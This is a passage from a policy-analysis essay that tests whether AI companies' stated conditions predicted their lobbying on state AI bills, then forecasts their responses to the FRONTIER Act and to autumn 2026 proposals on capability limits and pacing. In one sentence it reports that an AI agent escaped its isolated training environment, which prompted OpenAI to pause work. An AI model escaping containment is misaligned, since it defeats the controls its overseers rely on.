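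If endorsements are only cover, companies should oppose every bill, so this explanation makes the same predictions as always guessing "oppose" and scores 7. If companies instead seek competitive advantage, they should support a bill only when it costs them far less than it costs their rivals. None of the five had a clear advantage of that size on any of these bills, so this explanation also predicts opposition throughout and scores 7. A looser version, in which the three developers with similar safety frameworks gain an advantage over Meta and xAI, scores 6.

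The political opportunity rule is harder to apply, because a forecaster has to judge whether opponents could still stop each bill. They could still stop SB 1047, since Newsom had already warned against over-regulating, and the AI provisions in Massachusetts, which the House had left out. In Illinois, some law looked likely after two other states had acted. In New York, the legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, so the rule predicts that a company would press the governor for a milder version, as OpenAI did. A forecaster could judge SB 53 either way, but because OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides, the rule would be right about exactly one of them in either case. In total, the rule gets 9 of 13 predictions right.

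The simplest alternative method predicts that a company will repeat its last declared position, whatever its conditions or the bill. It can't be used for SB 1047, the first bill in the series, so it covers only the other eight pairs. For Google on the Massachusetts bill, the last declared position is its opposition to SB 1047, since its silence in between doesn't count as a position.

| Rule | All 13 pairs | The 8 pairs after SB 1047 |
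|---|---|---|
| Endorsement as cover | 7 (54%) | 4 (50%) |
| Conditions taken at their word | 11 (85%) | 7 (88%) |
| Competitive advantage | 7 (54%) | 4 (50%) |
| Political opportunity | 9 (69%) | 6 (75%) |
| Same as last time | No forecast for SB 1047 | 6 (75%) |

Reading a company's conditions therefore beat looking up its last position by a single pair, OpenAI in Massachusetts.

These scores concern only the conditions. The table can't show whether endorsing regulation predicts support for it, because every company in the table had endorsed some form of regulation.

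### Conditions or companies?

The score of 11 out of 13 looks much less impressive when the pairs are sorted by company. Anthropic has four pairs, and in all of them the bill met Anthropic's conditions and the company didn't oppose it. Google has two, and in both the bill breached Google's conditions and the company opposed it. Meta and xAI have one each. None of these four companies faced both a bill that met its conditions and one that breached them, so we can't tell from these pairs whether their positions would have changed with the bill.

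OpenAI is the only company that faced both a bill that met its conditions and bills that breached them. It opposed the one that met them but only three of the four that breached them, which is the reverse of the pattern the conditions would predict. Predictions based on the conditions were right for OpenAI 3 times out of 5, whereas always guessing "oppose" would have been right 4 times.

A cruder rule does as well as the conditions. Predicting that Anthropic never opposes a bill and every other company always does is also right for 11 of the 13 pairs, missing only xAI on SB 1047 and OpenAI on SB 315. The rule comes from looking at the results, so nobody would have had good reason to trust it much in early 2024. But it shows that the table can't separate the claim that conditions predict lobbying from the claim that companies friendlier to regulation set conditions that bills happen to meet.

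### How little thirteen pairs can settle

Four of the pairs rest on weaker evidence than the others. They are xAI and Meta on SB 1047, OpenAI on the RAISE Act and Google in Massachusetts. The conditions rule gets all four right, so leaving them out reduces its score to 7 of 9. A standard way to find which true success rates are compatible with such a score is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

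Here p is the share correct, n is the number of pairs, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 7/9 and n = 9, the top of the formula is 0.991 ± 0.345 and the bottom is 1.427, so the interval runs from about 45 to 94 per cent. Always guessing "won't oppose" is right for 5 of these nine pairs, or 56 per cent. That falls within the interval, so the conditions rule could be excellent or no better than making the same guess for every company and bill.

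The full table gives a narrower interval, about 58 to 96 per cent. Another check is to hold the seven breaches fixed and assign the seven oppositions to the pairs at random. Of the 1,716 possible assignments, 43, or about one in 40, put at least six oppositions among the breaches. That would be fairly strong evidence if the pairs were independent.

They aren't independent, because the same few companies keep turning up. OpenAI and Anthropic account for eight of the nine firmer pairs. If OpenAI's policy team changes its mind about state laws, several forecasts can go wrong together. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

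n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the average number of pairs per company and ρ measures how strongly the results for one company go together. With nine pairs from three companies, m is 3. If ρ were 0.5 (an invented figure, since nobody could estimate it from so few cases), the nine pairs would be worth about 4.5 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 34 to 96 per cent.

Waiting for more bills would help only up to a point, because as m grows, n_eff approaches the number of companies divided by ρ. With five companies and a ρ of 0.5, n_eff can't exceed 10. Reliably distinguishing a rule that is right 80 per cent of the time from one that is right 54 per cent of the time takes about 26 independent pairs, so the test would need more companies, such as cloud providers, chipmakers and smaller developers. The Future of Life Institute's company-by-company tables would be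 a useful starting point, since they also cover DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, but they record positions without matching them to earlier conditions.

### Changing the disputed codes

The next table shows how the conditions rule scores when the disputed codes are changed. The last column gives the best score possible from making the same guess every time, either "oppose" or "won't oppose".

| Change | Conditions rule | Best constant guess |
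|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| OpenAI was neutral on SB 53, since its letter didn't name the bill | 10 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| SB 1047 met Meta's condition | 10 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| SB 53 breached Anthropic's whistleblower request | 10 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Anthropic's 2024 worry about auditors still applied in Massachusetts | 10 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| All four of these changes | 7 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
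| Altman had already set a federal-only condition in 2023 | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| SB 315 met OpenAI's condition by accepting an equivalent federal standard | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Both of the last two changes | 13 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

Each change is defensible by itself. Without misstating any facts, a coder who wanted to prove the companies sincere could raise the rule to a perfect score, and one who wanted to prove them insincere could make it no better than guessing the same outcome every time. The people who coded the original table already knew how the companies had behaved, which is the main reason to trust their codes less than forecasts made in advance.

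How silence is counted could also change the result. Google, Meta and xAI took no position on SB 53 in time to count as support or opposition. Google was also silent on the RAISE Act, as was xAI according to the Future of Life Institute. If these five silences count as "did not oppose", the conditions rule is right on 14 of 18 pairs and the best constant guess on 11. The rule gets both Google pairs wrong, because the bills breached Google's conditions and Google itself said nothing. If opposition from TechNet and the other trade associations counts as Google's own, the rule is right on 16 pairs and the best constant guess on 9, so the rule's lead grows from three pairs to seven. Both counts leave out Meta's silence on the RAISE Act, since it is unclear whether the bill met Meta's condition.

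The table leaves out elastic conditions, such as Altman's concern about slowing American industry. Including that concern would turn one of the two misses into a success, but it would explain OpenAI's opposition to any other bill just as well.

Amendments also affect the scores. The table scores each bill as it stood when the company took its position, so it uses SB 53 after Wiener's amendments but the RAISE Act before Hochul's. If OpenAI had waited for the signed version of the RAISE Act, it might have been counted as a supporter. A high score for the conditions rule can therefore partly reflect how much sponsors conceded, which matters to a legislator deciding whether to make concessions.

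Finally, these five bills are famous, and most of the 781 that OpenAI counted in early 2025 drew no published letter from any large developer. The 54 per cent base rate is too low if companies quietly stop many bills in committee, and too high if they accept many dull ones without comment, since reporters mostly cover contested bills.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Writing the forecast first avoids coding with hindsight. This is still possible for three endorsements from the autumn of 2026, because nobody yet knows what they will lead to.

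On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They also said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. Under the post's two principles, the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer that wants to pass a threshold should first show that its safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

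OpenAI addressed the proposal to other AI companies, and agreeing to shared limits is not the same as supporting a law. The proposal is still worth recording because OpenAI's reason for sharing the limits is that careful companies shouldn't fall behind careless ones. A law that bound every developer would solve that problem better than a voluntary agreement. OpenAI also says it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped its isolated training environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". If so, it has a commercial reason to want the same rules for everyone.

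The proposed yardstick is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to each word that actually comes next in a passage of N words, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and one that gave it one in two would have a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would be a minimum perplexity. A regulator could check this only if the law also fixed the test passage and the way of dividing it into words or fragments, since both affect the score. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and nobody can tell whether a bill sets such a threshold until someone defines a test for it.

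In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". This criticism is too harsh on the second principle, which would stop a developer that couldn't show adequate safeguards. It is fair on the first, which doesn't prohibit anything because its limit has no starting value and no fixed rule for loosening it.

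### Amodei's essays on pacing

In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's post and listed five elements that effective legislation should have: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without human guidance), and some way to pace the most advanced models.

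These five elements are better coded as requests than as conditions. Amodei wrote that legislation should have "at least" these five, which could mean that Anthropic will oppose any bill without them. But Anthropic praised the Massachusetts proposal, which has no speed limit, so on that reading the company would already have broken its own condition.

*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports the passages that contain Amodei's real conditions. Amodei wants a federal bill to "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further "in most areas". He also wants developers to remain liable under existing law for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with a safety statute. He considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

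The first of these conditions doesn't fit well with the draft bill that leaked in October. Amodei later disowned the bill's preemption language, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson had told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in Anthropic's framework and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". A forecaster should use the November condition because it is newer, but shouldn't assume that the company's lobbyists will insist on it.

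Anthropic has also done some of what it proposes. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. These steps slow the company's own work, so they are better evidence of sincerity than the essay. They also fit the competitive advantage explanation, since a company that already waits 14 days would lose little from a law that made its rivals wait too. On lobbying, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs saying in October that the company was still working out whether and how the pacing ideas could become policy language.

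### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and describes four layers of oversight, including board scrutiny and internal and external audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories left open the possibility of putting the framework into law.

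The accord is the weakest of the three as a predictor, because its signatories don't ask for a law or set conditions for supporting one. It is more useful as a list of duties they have said they can meet. If a bill required the kind of outside audits they have accepted, they could object to the penalties or the choice of auditor, but they would struggle to call the audits themselves unworkable. Meta is the company to watch, because it signed this accord, which has no law behind it, after refusing to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with binding law.

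| Endorsement | Conditions | Bill features that would breach them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 30 November | Same limits for every frontier developer; limits that can loosen; progress allowed once safeguards are shown to be enough ("enough" is elastic) | A limit on some frontier developers only; a permanent cap; a threshold with no way past it |
| Amodei, September and 30 November | Federal law mainly a floor; existing liability kept and based on fault; no complete halt | A general bar on stricter state safety laws; immunity for developers that comply; liability without fault; an indefinite ban on development |
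| White House accord, 29 September | None stated | None strictly; fines, suspensions or auditors chosen by the government would go beyond what the companies accepted |

### Forecasts

According to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could pass an AI bill despite a cool response from the White House. The FRONTIER Act lapses if it hasn't become law by the end of the old Congress, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors from both parties, which makes a new version fairly likely.

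A reintroduced FRONTIER Act would be the best test available. It meets OpenAI's checkable conditions and breaches Anthropic's by barring new state duties on catastrophic risk, and the table includes no bill that does either. If the companies act on their conditions, OpenAI should accept the bill and Anthropic should resist it. If they repeat what they did last time, OpenAI should resist it, as it did in Massachusetts, and Anthropic should accept it.

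The table provides starting probabilities, but it has so few pairs that it is wise to add one imaginary case to each cell before dividing. The chance that a company opposes a bill is then (6 + 1) / (7 + 2), or 78 per cent, if the bill breaches a condition, and (1 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 25 per cent, if it doesn't. OpenAI's record is a reason to raise its second figure to perhaps 35 per cent. Anthropic's first figure should be much lower, because the company has never opposed a bill in the table.

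These forecasts date from December 2026. The first three are void unless someone reintroduces the FRONTIER Act, with its assessments and preemption broadly intact, by 31 December 2027.

| Forecast | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI does not oppose the reintroduced FRONTIER Act | Six months after introduction | 65% |
| Anthropic publicly asks for narrower preemption in it | Six months after introduction | 80% |
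| Anthropic opposes it (−1 or −2) | Six months after introduction | 25% |
| OpenAI asks a legislature to pass a named bill that would hold developers at a capability threshold until they show safeguards | 30 June 2027 | 10% |
| Anthropic asks a legislature to pass a named bill with a binding speed limit on AI-led AI research | 30 June 2027 | 20% |
| At least three of the accord's six signatories ask Congress to pass a named bill that makes outside audits compulsory | 31 December 2027 | 20% |
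| Meta is one of them | 31 December 2027 | 10% |

The two November proposals have low figures because both go well beyond any bill now before Congress, and companies seldom ask lawmakers to pass something that nobody has drafted. The low figures don't imply that either company is lying. If either company published bill text or found a sponsor in the first months of 2027, its figure should rise sharply.

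Anyone can score the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The forecast about OpenAI and the FRONTIER Act would score 0.12 if right and 0.42 if wrong. Saying 50 per cent every time scores 0.25, so the forecasts need to average less than that to do better.

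### What a legislator should ask

The most useful question is which existing bill the company would support today as written. The FRONTIER Act and the Massachusetts proposal both have published text, and a company could also name Illinois's law as a model for another state. Naming a bill replaces "sensible" or "light-touch" regulation with specific text that a reader can check. An answer of "none of them" is also informative, provided the company then has to say which clause it objects to.

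If the company names a clause, the legislator should ask for replacement wording and a signed promise to support the bill once lawmakers adopt that wording. The promise should also cover the case where lawmakers adopt only some of the requested changes. Anthropic's promise on SB 1047 didn't, so Wiener made large concessions without learning which changes mattered most. It also helps to ask whether the list of conditions is complete.

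A company that prefers federal rules should say which state rules it would accept if Congress hasn't acted by a particular date. It should also say which trade associations speak for it on the bill. If TechNet opposes a bill and Google is silent on it, a legislator can reasonably ask Google whether it agrees with TechNet, and put the reply on the public record.

The autumn's endorsements warrant more specific questions. OpenAI could say what perplexity should be the first limit, which text it should be measured on, and who should have the power to enforce it. Anthropic could list the areas in which states should not be free to go further, since "most areas" implies exceptions. The accord's signatories could say which of their commitments they would oppose writing into law, and why those commitments should not be enforceable if they expect to keep them.

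These questions are worth asking early, while the bill still seems likely to fail, because a precise answer then is better evidence of sincerity than one given a week before the final vote.
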